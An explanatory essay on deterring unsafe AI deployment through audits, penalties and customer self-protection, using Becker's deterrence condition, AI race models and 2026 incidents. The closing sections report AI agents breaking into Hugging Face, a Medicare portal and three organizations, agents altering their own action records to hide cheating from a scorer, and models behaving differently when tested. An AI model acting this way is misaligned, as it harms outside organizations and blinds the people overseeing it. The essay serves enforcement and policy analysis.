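# Deterring unsafe AI deployment with audits, penalties and customer self-protection

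## When the threat of a penalty changes a developer's decision

Deterrence means discouraging violations through the threat of a penalty. Economists have analysed it since Jeremy Bentham wrote on punishment in the eighteenth century, and tax offices and environmental inspectorates rely on it. It also applies to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Such a company can sometimes earn more by releasing a system before finishing the safety work, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. A regulator, legislature or large buyer that wants the work finished has to make early release less profitable than waiting. Audits help by raising the chance that a violation is discovered, and penalties by raising what the company loses if it is. Customers' efforts to protect themselves also affect how profitable early release is.

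### The parties and the violation

The decision involves four parties. The developer builds the AI model. The customer is a firm or public body that buys access to the model and uses it in its own work or products. A third party is anyone harmed by the model who neither built it nor bought access to it. The enforcer is whoever can investigate the developer and impose a penalty, usually a regulator, prosecutor or court.

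Unsafe deployment means releasing an AI system, or using it internally, without the safeguards or tests that the law or the developer's published commitments require. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a safeguard as any technical measure or process meant to keep an AI system from doing harm.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes several travel agencies that answer travellers' questions with a chatbot built on a developer's language model. A traveller asks about the terms for cancelling a booking, and the chatbot gives legal advice that it should not give. Suppose the developer had publicly promised to test every new model for this fault, but released one without running the test. That release is an unsafe deployment. The agency is the customer, and the misadvised traveller is a third party.

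Skipping the test is the violation, so this would still be an unsafe deployment even if no traveller ever asked about cancellations. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a dictionary survey of the economics of enforcement, make the same distinction using a chemicals firm. The state can punish the firm for using a substandard tank, or wait and punish it if the tank ruptures. Punishing the act allows the enforcer to intervene before anyone gets hurt.

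Polinsky and Shavell also explain why society may need a public enforcer even though victims can sue. Private suits work well when victims know who injured them, but when the injurer is hard to identify or find, public investigation may be necessary. AI seems likely to produce many such cases. A job applicant rejected by a faulty screening model may never learn that a model was involved, let alone that its developer skipped a test.

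### The deterrence condition

In an invented example, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion has a new model ready except for one safety test that the law requires. Skipping the test would let the company launch eight weeks early and earn an extra $300 million in profit, which is about $5.4 million for each day gained and 1.5% of annual revenue. The gain, G, is the extra profit a developer expects from deploying unsafely instead of safely.

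Whether the developer skips the test also depends on two more quantities. The detection probability, p, is the chance that an enforcer finds, proves and sanctions the violation. The penalty, F, is everything the developer loses if it is sanctioned, expressed in money: the fine, any damages, and lost sales if the enforcer takes the model off the market.

The economist Gary Becker supplied the calculation that joins the three. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, did without special theories of the criminal character. On his account a person commits an offence when its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker wrote the offender's prospects as an average of two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With probability p the offender has the income from the offence and pays the punishment; otherwise he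 has the income and pays nothing. For a developer that counts only money, the average is

p × (G − F) + (1 − p) × G = G − p × F.

Safe deployment counts as zero here, because G already measures profit relative to it. Unsafe deployment therefore pays as long as G is larger than p × F, and it stops paying once

p × F ≥ G.

This is the deterrence condition. In the invented example p × F has to reach $300 million. If detection were certain, a penalty of $300 million would be enough. If the enforcer caught one violation in ten, the penalty would have to be $3 billion, and at one in a hundred it would have to be $30 billion, which is a year and a half of the company's revenue. (These probabilities only illustrate the arithmetic; they are not estimates.)

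A penalty that meets the deterrence condition will stop a developer, whether or not the developer ought to stop. Polinsky and Shavell base the fine on the harm instead of the gain. If a violation does harm h to others, they set the fine at h divided by p, so the expected fine equals the harm and a violator goes ahead only when its gain is larger. Where the harm exceeds the gain, as legislators presumably believe when they make a test compulsory, this fine also satisfies the deterrence condition. Where the gain exceeds the harm, a fine large enough to satisfy the condition would over-regulate by blocking a release worth having.

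### What has to be true for the condition to hold

Deterrence depends on what the developer believes p and F to be. If an enforcer triples its inspections in secret, the developer's launch decision next month won't change. Becker denied that his approach required perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, and the condition still applies to a developer that guesses, but p and F then stand for its guesses.

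The developer also has to care only about expected money. Such a company would treat a certain loss of $300 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $3 billion as equivalent. Managers who dislike risk would fear the second more, so heavy penalties would deter them better than the expected loss suggests. Managers who like risk would respond more to the odds of getting caught than to the size of the penalty. Becker saw signs of a liking for risk in two statistical studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the size of the punishment did. However, studies of crimes such as burglary and car theft are weak evidence about how corporate boards behave.

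Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the people who run and staff AI companies care about more than profit, including what their products do to others. They still analyse companies that seek only profit, as a kind of worst case, but warn that treating companies as driven by profit can help to make them so. The deterrence condition is also best read as a worst case, because a penalty that stops a developer with no scruples should usually stop one that has some.

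The developer must be able to pay. Once a penalty takes everything a company owns, making it larger adds no threat.

In Becker's formula, an offender who is caught keeps the proceeds and pays the penalty on top, which is why G appears in both outcomes above. If the enforcer also takes back the profit, that sum is part of F. If the enforcer takes back only the profit, the developer loses nothing by trying and the condition can't be met, because F equals G and p × G is less than G whenever detection is less than certain.

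The baseline also assumes that a developer that complies pays no penalty. Polinsky and Shavell drop this assumption. If the enforcer sometimes penalizes developers that did run the test, complying also carries an expected penalty, and deterrence depends on the difference between a violator's chance of paying and a compliant developer's. If 20% of violators and 5% of compliant developers pay, deterrence is the same as with a 15% detection probability and no wrongful penalties. Mistakenly letting a violator go free lowers p directly.

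### Why Becker favoured heavy fines and few inspections

An offender who cares only about expected money responds only to p × F, the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. Becker drew a policy conclusion from this that still shapes the field. Catching people is expensive because it takes investigators, lawyers and judges, while a fine costs society almost nothing because the money only changes hands. An enforcer can therefore halve the chance of detection, double the fine, and keep the same deterrent while spending less on enforcement. Becker extended this reasoning to the point where p is close to zero and F is enormous.

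Polinsky and Shavell restate the result as a rule that the fine should be as large as possible. They add that the enforcer should stop somewhat short of perfect deterrence. In the last few violations the enforcer could prevent, violators gain about as much as everyone else loses, so preventing them achieves little and costs money.

The argument has weaknesses even in the setting it was made for. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, in which case raising F lowers p. Eighteenth-century English law prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the courts seldom carried it out. Polinsky and Shavell show that if violators dislike risk, the best fine may be well below the maximum, because even a small chance of ruin harms the people who bear it. Penalties can also affect the enforcer's incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*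 (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to the training of AI models, with one program that solves problems and another that audits it. Heavier penalties can give the auditor less reason to check, since there is less to find.

AI adds three reasons for doubt. Detection probably starts out low, because the developer controls much of the evidence an enforcer would need, as Burnat and Davidson (2026) argue in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. That leaves little room to reduce detection further in exchange for a larger penalty. When detection is very unlikely, the penalty needed to deter the developer may be more than it can pay, and Becker accepted that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources. Some of the possible harm is also irreversible, so a later penalty could not repair it.

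### How customers change both sides of the condition

The gain from an early launch comes largely from sales, so it depends on what customers will buy. Askell and colleagues set out the standard argument from the economics of product safety that buyers who know how safe a product is will refuse a dangerous one or pay less for it. In Burnat and Davidson's model, which has a developer, a customer and a regulator, the developer's benefit is zero if the customer doesn't adopt. In practice, customers can also refuse in part. A bank might let a new model draft internal memos but keep it away from loan decisions, which would reduce the developer's G by whatever the bank would have paid for the rest.

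In the basic version of Tsoy's model, accidents directly harm only the developer's customers, through damaged reputations or regulatory penalties. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer AI model is worth more to customers, which raises the access fee they negotiate with the developer. But the developer captures only part of that extra value, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or the market as a whole. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors that more safety training can reduce, so the result shouldn't be applied to catastrophic risks, which the analysis excludes.

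Pressure from buyers is also limited because customers often can't tell how safe a model is, any more than they can inspect aviation software. Buyers also have little commercial reason to pay for the safety of outsiders. Askell and colleagues give the example of the 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in buying the car, as well as the people inside it, who had some.

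Customers also affect the condition through p. They use the model for real work every day, so they are well placed to notice faults that an enforcer with occasional access would miss. In Burnat and Davidson's model, usable evidence is more likely to come to light when customers monitor more and when the developer chooses to be more open to audits. Burnat and Davidson also find that customers monitor less when changing developers would be costly, because evidence is less useful to a customer that can't credibly threaten to leave.

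In Becker's earlier model, each potential victim also spends money to raise the chance of convicting anyone who offends against them. He expected offenders to respond strongly to one victim's precautions because they could target someone else. But a developer may sell the same model to thousands of customers, so a fault that one of them documents and reports can expose the whole release.

The two effects compound, because the smallest penalty that deters is G divided by p. If customers' caution cuts G by a third and their reports raise p by half, the necessary penalty falls to four ninths of its former size. In the invented example, with an initial detection probability of one in ten, it would drop from $3 billion to about $1.3 billion.

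## Estimating what a developer gains by deploying unsafely

A developer that skips a safety test sells its model earlier, saves the cost of the test and may pull ahead of its rivals. Its gain, G, is the value of these benefits minus its own expected loss from an accident caused by the untested model.

In the invented example, the $300 million might break down as follows. Eight extra weeks of sales bring in $240 million of profit, and skipping the test saves $20 million. Customers who sign up because the model arrived first, and then stay, are worth another $100 million. The developer thinks skipping the test raises the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. Such an accident would cost it $3 billion in repairs and departing customers, so the developer subtracts an expected loss of $60 million. Court-awarded damages already count towards the penalty, F, so subtracting them here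 would count them twice. Harm to third parties reduces G only if it also causes the developer some loss.

Estimating sales and testing costs is ordinary accounting. The value of a lead is harder to estimate because it depends on what rivals do, and economists and game theorists have built models of races to estimate it.

### A race with a prize at the end

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues describe two developers competing to be the first to dominate some field with AI. In each round, a developer plays either Safe or Unsafe. Safe costs c and moves it forward one step, while Unsafe costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than one. The developers also divide a benefit b each round, which represents income from products they sell along the way, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize, B.

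A developer that plays Unsafe faces two risks. The first is a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is r if the developer always plays Unsafe, half of r if it does so half the time, and zero if it never does. The second is that its unsafe conduct may be discovered in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had AI models play this race with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. In a single round, developers split the benefit b in proportion to their speed, and c is subtracted from the share of any developer that plays Safe. If both play Safe, each gets 2 − 1 = 1.0. If only one plays Unsafe, the speeds are 1.5 and 1, so the Unsafe developer gets 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 and the Safe one gets 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. If both play Unsafe, each gets 2.0.

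| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Within one round, switching from Safe to Unsafe gains a developer 1.4 whatever the rival does: 1.0 in saved safety cost and 0.4 from a larger market share. Once there is a prize, the gain also depends on the rival's choice.

The race in Pham and colleagues' game lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it averages nine rounds. The developer that is further ahead at the end wins 100, and a tie splits the prize. Only a developer that wins or ties can suffer the setback, in which case it loses the prize and all its earlier income. These rules give the following average payoffs for developers that make the same choice in every round.

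| Setback risk, r | Rival always Safe: play Safe | Play Unsafe | G | Rival always Unsafe: play Safe | Play Unsafe | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 109.4 | +50.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | +55.8 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 48.6 | −10.4 | 5.4 | 27.2 | +21.8 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 12.2 | −46.8 | 5.4 | 6.8 | +1.4 |

For example, when two Safe developers compete, each earns 1.0 in each of nine rounds plus half the prize, for a total of 59. An Unsafe developer facing a Safe one earns 2.4 in each of nine rounds plus the whole prize, for a total of 121.6, which it keeps with probability 1 − r.

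The middle row matters most for an enforcer because the sign of G there depends on the rival's conduct. With a setback risk of 60%, a developer loses 10.4 by cutting corners if its rival is careful and gains 21.8 if its rival isn't, even though its own safety costs and accident risk are the same in both cases. An enforcer that studied only this developer could conclude that it didn't need to be deterred. This dependence also helps the enforcer, because a penalty that keeps one developer playing Safe reduces what the other can gain by playing Unsafe.

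### Where a penalty helps and where it over-regulates

Han and colleagues derive two cut-offs for races in which the prize dwarfs the income earned along the way. Two Safe developers split the prize. Two Unsafe developers also split it, but they finish s times as fast and each keeps its share with probability 1 − r. Safety is therefore the better arrangement for both when (1 − r) × s is less than 1, that is, when

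r > 1 − 1/s.

That doesn't mean they will choose it. In the model developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a Safe or an Unsafe rival. Playing Unsafe wins the whole prize from the first and half of it from the second. Playing Safe wins half from the first and nothing from the second. Unsafe play thus collects three times as much prize on top of its advantage in speed, and safe conduct spreads only when

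r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, the cut-offs are setback risks of 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers play Safe out of self-interest, so a penalty adds little. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they play Unsafe even though they would all earn more if everyone played Safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and find a case for regulation there. Below 0.33, a setback is unlikely enough that developers do better on average by rushing, and a penalty that slows them down is over-regulation. The table includes one risk level from each range. At a 10% risk, two Unsafe developers earn 61.2 each, slightly more than the 59 each would earn if both played Safe.

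*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up paper, adds developers that play Safe and also punish Unsafe rivals, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. Punishing slows both the rival and the punisher. If the punishment is severe enough to halt the race, safe conduct prevails across the whole dilemma zone. But when speed is socially better, punishment holds back innovation. Rewards that speed up careful developers avoid that problem in several of the cases the paper examines.

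Using these results to argue against penalties requires care, because "better" here means a higher average payoff for the developers in the race. The calculation leaves out everyone else, whom safety laws usually exist to protect. If each setback did as much harm to outsiders as to the developer, the lower cut-off would fall by half, to about 0.17, and much of what looked like over-regulation would be justified.

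The chance of being found out appears in neither cut-off. In the main example of Han and colleagues (2019), a race of 100 steps has a prize of 10,000, or 100 a step, against a shared benefit of only 4 a round, so losing a round's income is trivial by comparison. With a 60% setback risk, Unsafe play took over even with a 50% chance of exposure in every round. When the race was a million steps long, the prize was worth only 0.01 a step, and a high enough chance of exposure made Unsafe play rare. (In such long races, developers can even be more cautious than is best for them collectively.) A penalty scaled to current income may therefore deter a developer that lives off current sales but not one that believes it is close to a decisive lead.

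### How people and AI models played the race

Pham and colleagues took their rules from an experiment with human players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company. Players could see both companies' previous moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The analysis covers 338 participants, who faced a maximum setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

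The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants played Unsafe about as often at a risk of 60% as at 90%. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played. The first result is striking because, in the version of the evolutionary model that Pham and colleagues report, Unsafe play falls from 98% of moves at the middle risk level to about 2% at the highest.

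The rival's last move did predict Unsafe play. Among participants who were level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were roughly 1.8 times as high if they had seen the rival play Unsafe. Participants who were behind also seemed readier to take risks than those who were ahead, but this finding is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the fullest analysis, it is statistically significant at the usual threshold only when the researchers also account for each player's opening move.

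Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after the planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The participants were also online recruits playing a short game, not company directors, and their choices couldn't hurt anyone outside it. Still, the findings fit the table above. If companies behave similarly, an enforcer may achieve more by changing what a developer expects of its rivals than by reminding it of its own accident risk.

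AI models would be a cheap substitute for human players if they behaved similarly. Pham and colleagues tested seven models and compared the first five rounds with the human data. People played Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 22% and 33%, and three Google Gemini models between 73% and 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but that similarity can mislead because human players' strategies varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of their own.

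The researchers also checked whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven, recalled the rules correctly in 97% of tests, but it updated the state of the race correctly in only 22% and calculated an expected payoff correctly in 17%. These results may not carry over to larger models, but they are a reason to distrust any estimate of G that comes from having AI models play developers.

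### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

A setback in these games falls on the developer that took the risk. Some people fear accidents so large that every developer would suffer, whoever caused them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this prospect doesn't make everyone careful.

In Tan's model two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any human cognitive task. Deployment costs I. With probability 1 − r the system works as intended and the leader wins an asset worth V. With probability r it goes catastrophically wrong and each rival loses D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

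leader: (1 − r) × V − r × D − I

follower: −r × D.

The advantage of leading over following is the difference between the two payoffs, (1 − r) × V − I. The loss from the catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so its size doesn't affect the decision to race.

In a hypothetical case, deployment costs $10 billion, the chance of catastrophe is 20% and each rival stands to lose $100 billion. Leading is better than following if the prize exceeds $12.5 billion. But once the leader counts its own potential loss from a catastrophe, deployment loses money on average unless the prize exceeds $37.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", because a rational developer there deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens the region, because doubling the potential loss to $200 billion raises the upper figure to $62.5 billion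 but doesn't change the lower one.

The effect can be even stronger if a developer trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if it deploys first and 25% if the rival does. Deploying first is then worth an extra 10% of D, or $10 billion, to the developer, and a worse catastrophe would increase its incentive to deploy first.

Liability works differently because only the developer that deploys has to pay it. It therefore doesn't cancel out, and it raises the trigger, which is the prize needed to make leading worthwhile. Tan shows that a liability of 2D, payable if the system goes wrong, raises the trigger to the prize at which the two rivals together break even. In the invented figures, the liability is $200 billion and the trigger becomes $62.5 billion. Smaller liabilities raise the trigger proportionally less. Tan accepts that nobody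 could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe and sees the rule as more useful for severe but survivable accidents.

Tan proposes that developers post the money in advance, since there may be no court left to collect it afterwards. They would forfeit it if they deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not anything went wrong. The formula for 2D doesn't quite match this proposal, because it has the developer pay only after a failure. If forfeiture were certain, 2 × r × D, or $40 billion in the invented figures, would have the same effect. Both amounts cover only the two racers' losses, so a regulator that also counted everyone else's would need a larger amount.

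Sharing the prize reduces G directly. If the runner-up were guaranteed half the prize, leading would bring no advantage to offset the cost of deployment, so developers would have no reason to rush.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Tan contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose whether to cooperate before a race begins, and cooperation can be stable if the loss from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The cancellation doesn't apply to ordinary accidents. If a travel chatbot gives bad advice, its developer loses customers and its rivals may gain them, so the developer's own loss still reduces G.

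### When developers slow down without enforcement

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a conclusion close to Tan's by a different argument. In their model, developers divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are spread over more developers, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number of developers, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to harm it more than help it. In *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago news article about the model, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

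In their model, a developer that can convincingly commit to moving slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down, and all of them may end up better off. This would explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A common rule would relieve them of the pressure to match a less careful rival.

Whether AI developers would slow down voluntarily became a practical question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier" and the leaders of several competing companies voiced support. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two developers that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

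In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a fixed speed g, expressed as a fraction of the fastest speed at which AI can advance. Each developer chooses its own speed at every moment. Its profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the more capable developer gets ahead of safety research, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Fudenberg and Koh summarize that risk in one number, the effective hazard. They compare the case where both developers always race with one where a developer in the lead may wait for its rival and safety research to catch up, after which both developers keep pace with safety research.

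The outcome depends on two cut-offs, (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α. In one illustration, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, permanent pacing is unstable, because either developer can do better by racing, whatever the other does. If it is above 1, universal racing is unstable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. The added safety is worth more to the leader than the ground it loses.

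Between the cut-offs, either pacing or racing can sustain itself. Both developers would prefer pacing, but neither can secure it by slowing down alone, because the rival might keep racing. The threat that the rival will race from then on can deter a developer from breaking away. That threat is weaker when developers can hide new capabilities inside the company for a time before release, because a developer that breaks away can then build a lead before its rival reacts. In much of the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough.

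In Tan's model, rival developers ignore the size of the catastrophe, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's a high enough risk restrains them. Tan's developer expects someone to deploy regardless, so holding back would not make it any safer. Fudenberg and Koh's leader controls the level of danger itself, because the risk depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety research. An enforcer therefore needs to judge which of these situations a developer believes it is in. A clear leader with one close rival has some reason to think that its own caution matters. One of eight evenly matched developers has much less reason to think so, and voluntary slowing is a poor substitute for a penalty in that case.

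### What an outsider can measure

None of these models gives a dollar figure for G. The speed advantages, prizes and hazards above are assumptions. Han and colleagues turned to theory partly because data on the AI race are hard to obtain.

An enforcer can estimate some parts of this gain reasonably well. It can work out roughly what eight weeks of sales are worth from the developer's revenue and prices, and it can ask developers that have run the required test how long it takes and what it costs. The value of a lead is much less certain. Past launches may show whether early customers stayed, but they can't show what a developer would pay for a decisive advantage that nobody has yet won. The accident term depends on the developer's private opinion of its own model.

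Uncertainty about those last two parts can outweigh everything else in the estimate. In the invented example, suppose the enforcer is confident of the $260 million from earlier sales and the skipped test, but thinks the lead could be worth anything from zero to $1 billion and the developer's expected accident loss could be anything from zero to $300 million. G then lies somewhere between −$40 million and $1.26 billion. At a detection probability of one in ten, the penalty needed to deter ranges from zero to $12.6 billion, compared with $3 billion under the central estimate.

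A developer arguing against a heavy penalty will probably play down the value of deploying first and stress how much an accident would hurt it. It may tell investors the opposite, so comparing the two accounts is worthwhile. Planning documents written before the launch should be more reliable than either account, but the enforcer would need the power to demand them.

It also makes sense to estimate G twice, once assuming that rivals comply and once assuming that they don't. The lower estimate, which assumes compliance, is safe to use only if enforcement also covers the serious rivals. A developer that expects a foreign competitor to skip the test will act on the higher estimate.

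Underestimating the developer's gain is worse than overestimating it, as long as the test is worth the delay. If the estimate is too low, the penalty won't deter the developer from skipping the test. If it is too high, the penalty is larger than necessary, but the developer can avoid it by running the test, so society loses little.

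## Estimating the chance that unsafe deployment is detected

An enforcer that knows G still can't set a penalty without p, because the smallest penalty that deters is G divided by p. Three things have to happen before a developer pays for a violation. Someone has to examine the deployment, the examination has to find the violation, and the enforcer has to prove its case and impose a sanction. The detection probability is the product of the three chances:

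p = chance of an examination × chance that it finds the violation × chance that the finding leads to a sanction.

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. In the invented example, the chances of being examined, caught and sanctioned are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so p is 0.15. Out of 100 developers that skipped the test, the enforcer would examine 60, catch 30 and sanction 15. Since skipping the test is worth $300 million, the penalty has to be at least $300 million divided by 0.15, or $2 billion.

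Errors in the factors compound. If the factors were really 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, p would be below 4% and the penalty would have to be $8.3 billion. If they were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, p would be 39% and $765 million would be enough. An enforcer could therefore feel fairly sure of each factor and still be unsure of the required penalty by a factor of ten.

More auditing can raise p only up to a limit. In the invented example, examining every deployment would raise p to only 0.25, because audits would still miss half the violations and half the findings would still lead to no penalty. If no law allows anyone to punish the conduct, the last factor is zero and so is p.

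### How often other offences come to light

Even for theft, p is low. In *Crime in the United States*, the FBI reported that police cleared 18.4% of larceny-thefts and 14.1% of burglaries in 2019, which usually means that they arrested and charged someone. Those figures leave out thefts that victims never reported, and some of the people charged go free, so a thief's chance of punishment is even lower. The difficulty with a burglary is finding out who did it, whereas after a model launch everyone knows who the developer is and the open question is whether it did anything wrong.

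Corporate fraud is a closer match, since the offender is a known company that keeps its own records. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds at large American public companies come to light. The estimate uses the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which its former clients had to hire new auditors and faced unusual scrutiny. The extra fraud that emerged at those companies, compared with others, gives an idea of how much normally stays hidden.

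A rate of one third roughly covers the first two factors, examination and finding. An enforcer with no data of its own could reasonably start from this rate, though there are reasons to think the rate for AI is lower. Shareholders lose money when a fraud collapses, so they have a reason to look for fraud and to sue. Accounting rules are also far more settled than rules about what makes a model safe.

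The Internal Revenue Service's estimates for 2014 to 2016 imply that Americans misreported about 1% of income when an employer reported it separately and withheld tax, and 55% of income that nobody else reported. These are rates of evasion, not detection, but they suggest how much an independent record matters. Most AI safety work has no such record. Pollution is an intermediate case, because an inspector can sample a river without the factory's permission, even if several factories share the river. An inspector has nothing similar to sample when a developer doesn't run a safety test.

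### Why nobody may look

Unsafe AI deployment may be harder to detect than burglary, which police usually hear about from the victim, because an AI developer's victims may not know they have been harmed. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic managed to reach two of the organizations after it found the breaches, and neither had noticed. Bad advice from a faulty model may be even harder to detect because, unlike an intrusion, it leaves no traces in the victim's own systems.

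Victims who know they were harmed may prefer not to complain. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and didn't sue. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, calls this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. A public enforcer that relied on complaints from such companies would miss some of the incidents they know about.

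A violation may also do no harm for years. A developer might skip a test for a fault that appears only under rare conditions, and those conditions might never occur before the developer retires the model. Without an accident, the enforcer may not investigate. If an accident happens four years later, the enforcer will be looking for records that the developer may have deleted and engineers who may have left.

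Internal use is harder for outsiders to detect than a release, because they have no reason to start asking questions about a model that never leaves the company. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis first published by Lawfare, expect developers to be the earliest users of their own models. The models they use internally will mostly be more capable than the ones they sell, and may run with fewer safeguards.

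It therefore makes sense to estimate p separately for releases and for internal use. In the invented example, suppose the developer had used the untested model only internally and the chance of an examination were 0.1 instead of 0.6. Then p would be 0.025, and if the gain were still $300 million, the penalty would have to be $12 billion.

### Why an examination may not lead to a sanction

The developer knows which tests it ran, what they showed and who decided to release the model. An outsider can question the model, but its answers don't reveal whether the developer tested it before launch. New tests may also be unreliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

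Evidence can also be damaged before anyone collects it. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions to hide their cheating from an automated scorer, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An investigator might have to rely on the same kind of record.

Harm is often hard to trace to one model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that the company reconstructed from more than 17,000 recorded events. When it published the disclosure, the company knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack but not which model the agent used. Few victims could investigate an incident that thoroughly. A traveller who gets bad advice from an agency's chatbot sees the agency's name, but the fault might lie in the developer's model, the agency's instructions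 or a document that the chatbot looked up.

Then the enforcer has to show that the developer fell short of some standard. This is easy in the invented example, because the law names the test and the developer either ran it or didn't. Real rules are vaguer. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, criticizes California's AI safety law, SB 53, for requiring large developers to publish safety commitments without setting a minimum for them. A developer could write that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant, or drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI expects that, without outside verification, the state will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

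Slabe addresses the problem of proof by proposing a criminal offence that shifts part of the burden to the developer. Prosecutors would have to show that an AI system caused serious harm, and the developer would be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. This would force the developer to produce the evidence it holds. Slabe concedes that offences of this kind rarely end in convictions. The offence also wouldn't cover a skipped test that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

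### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

Several incidents in 2026 are dated precisely enough to show how long a failure can stay hidden. In each, AI agents (models that act on a computer without step-by-step instructions) got into outside systems during a developer's internal work. It is unsettled whether any developer broke a law or a published commitment, so the incidents are evidence about delay but don't measure p.

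| Incident | When it happened | Developer found it | Affected organization learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | Later in September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Main attack 8–13 July | 20 July | Week of 13 July | 16 July |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |

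In the first case, the victim waited longest to be told. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that weren't public. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had a written record by 12 August, 54 days after the event. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, another 29 days later. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

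That adds up to 83 days. The prime minister's figure of 84, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, apparently combines an American date for the intrusion with an Australian date for the email. OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where government staff found it about 36 hours later. They did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

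Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first, through its own monitoring, and told the public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly on 21 July, according to Forlini.

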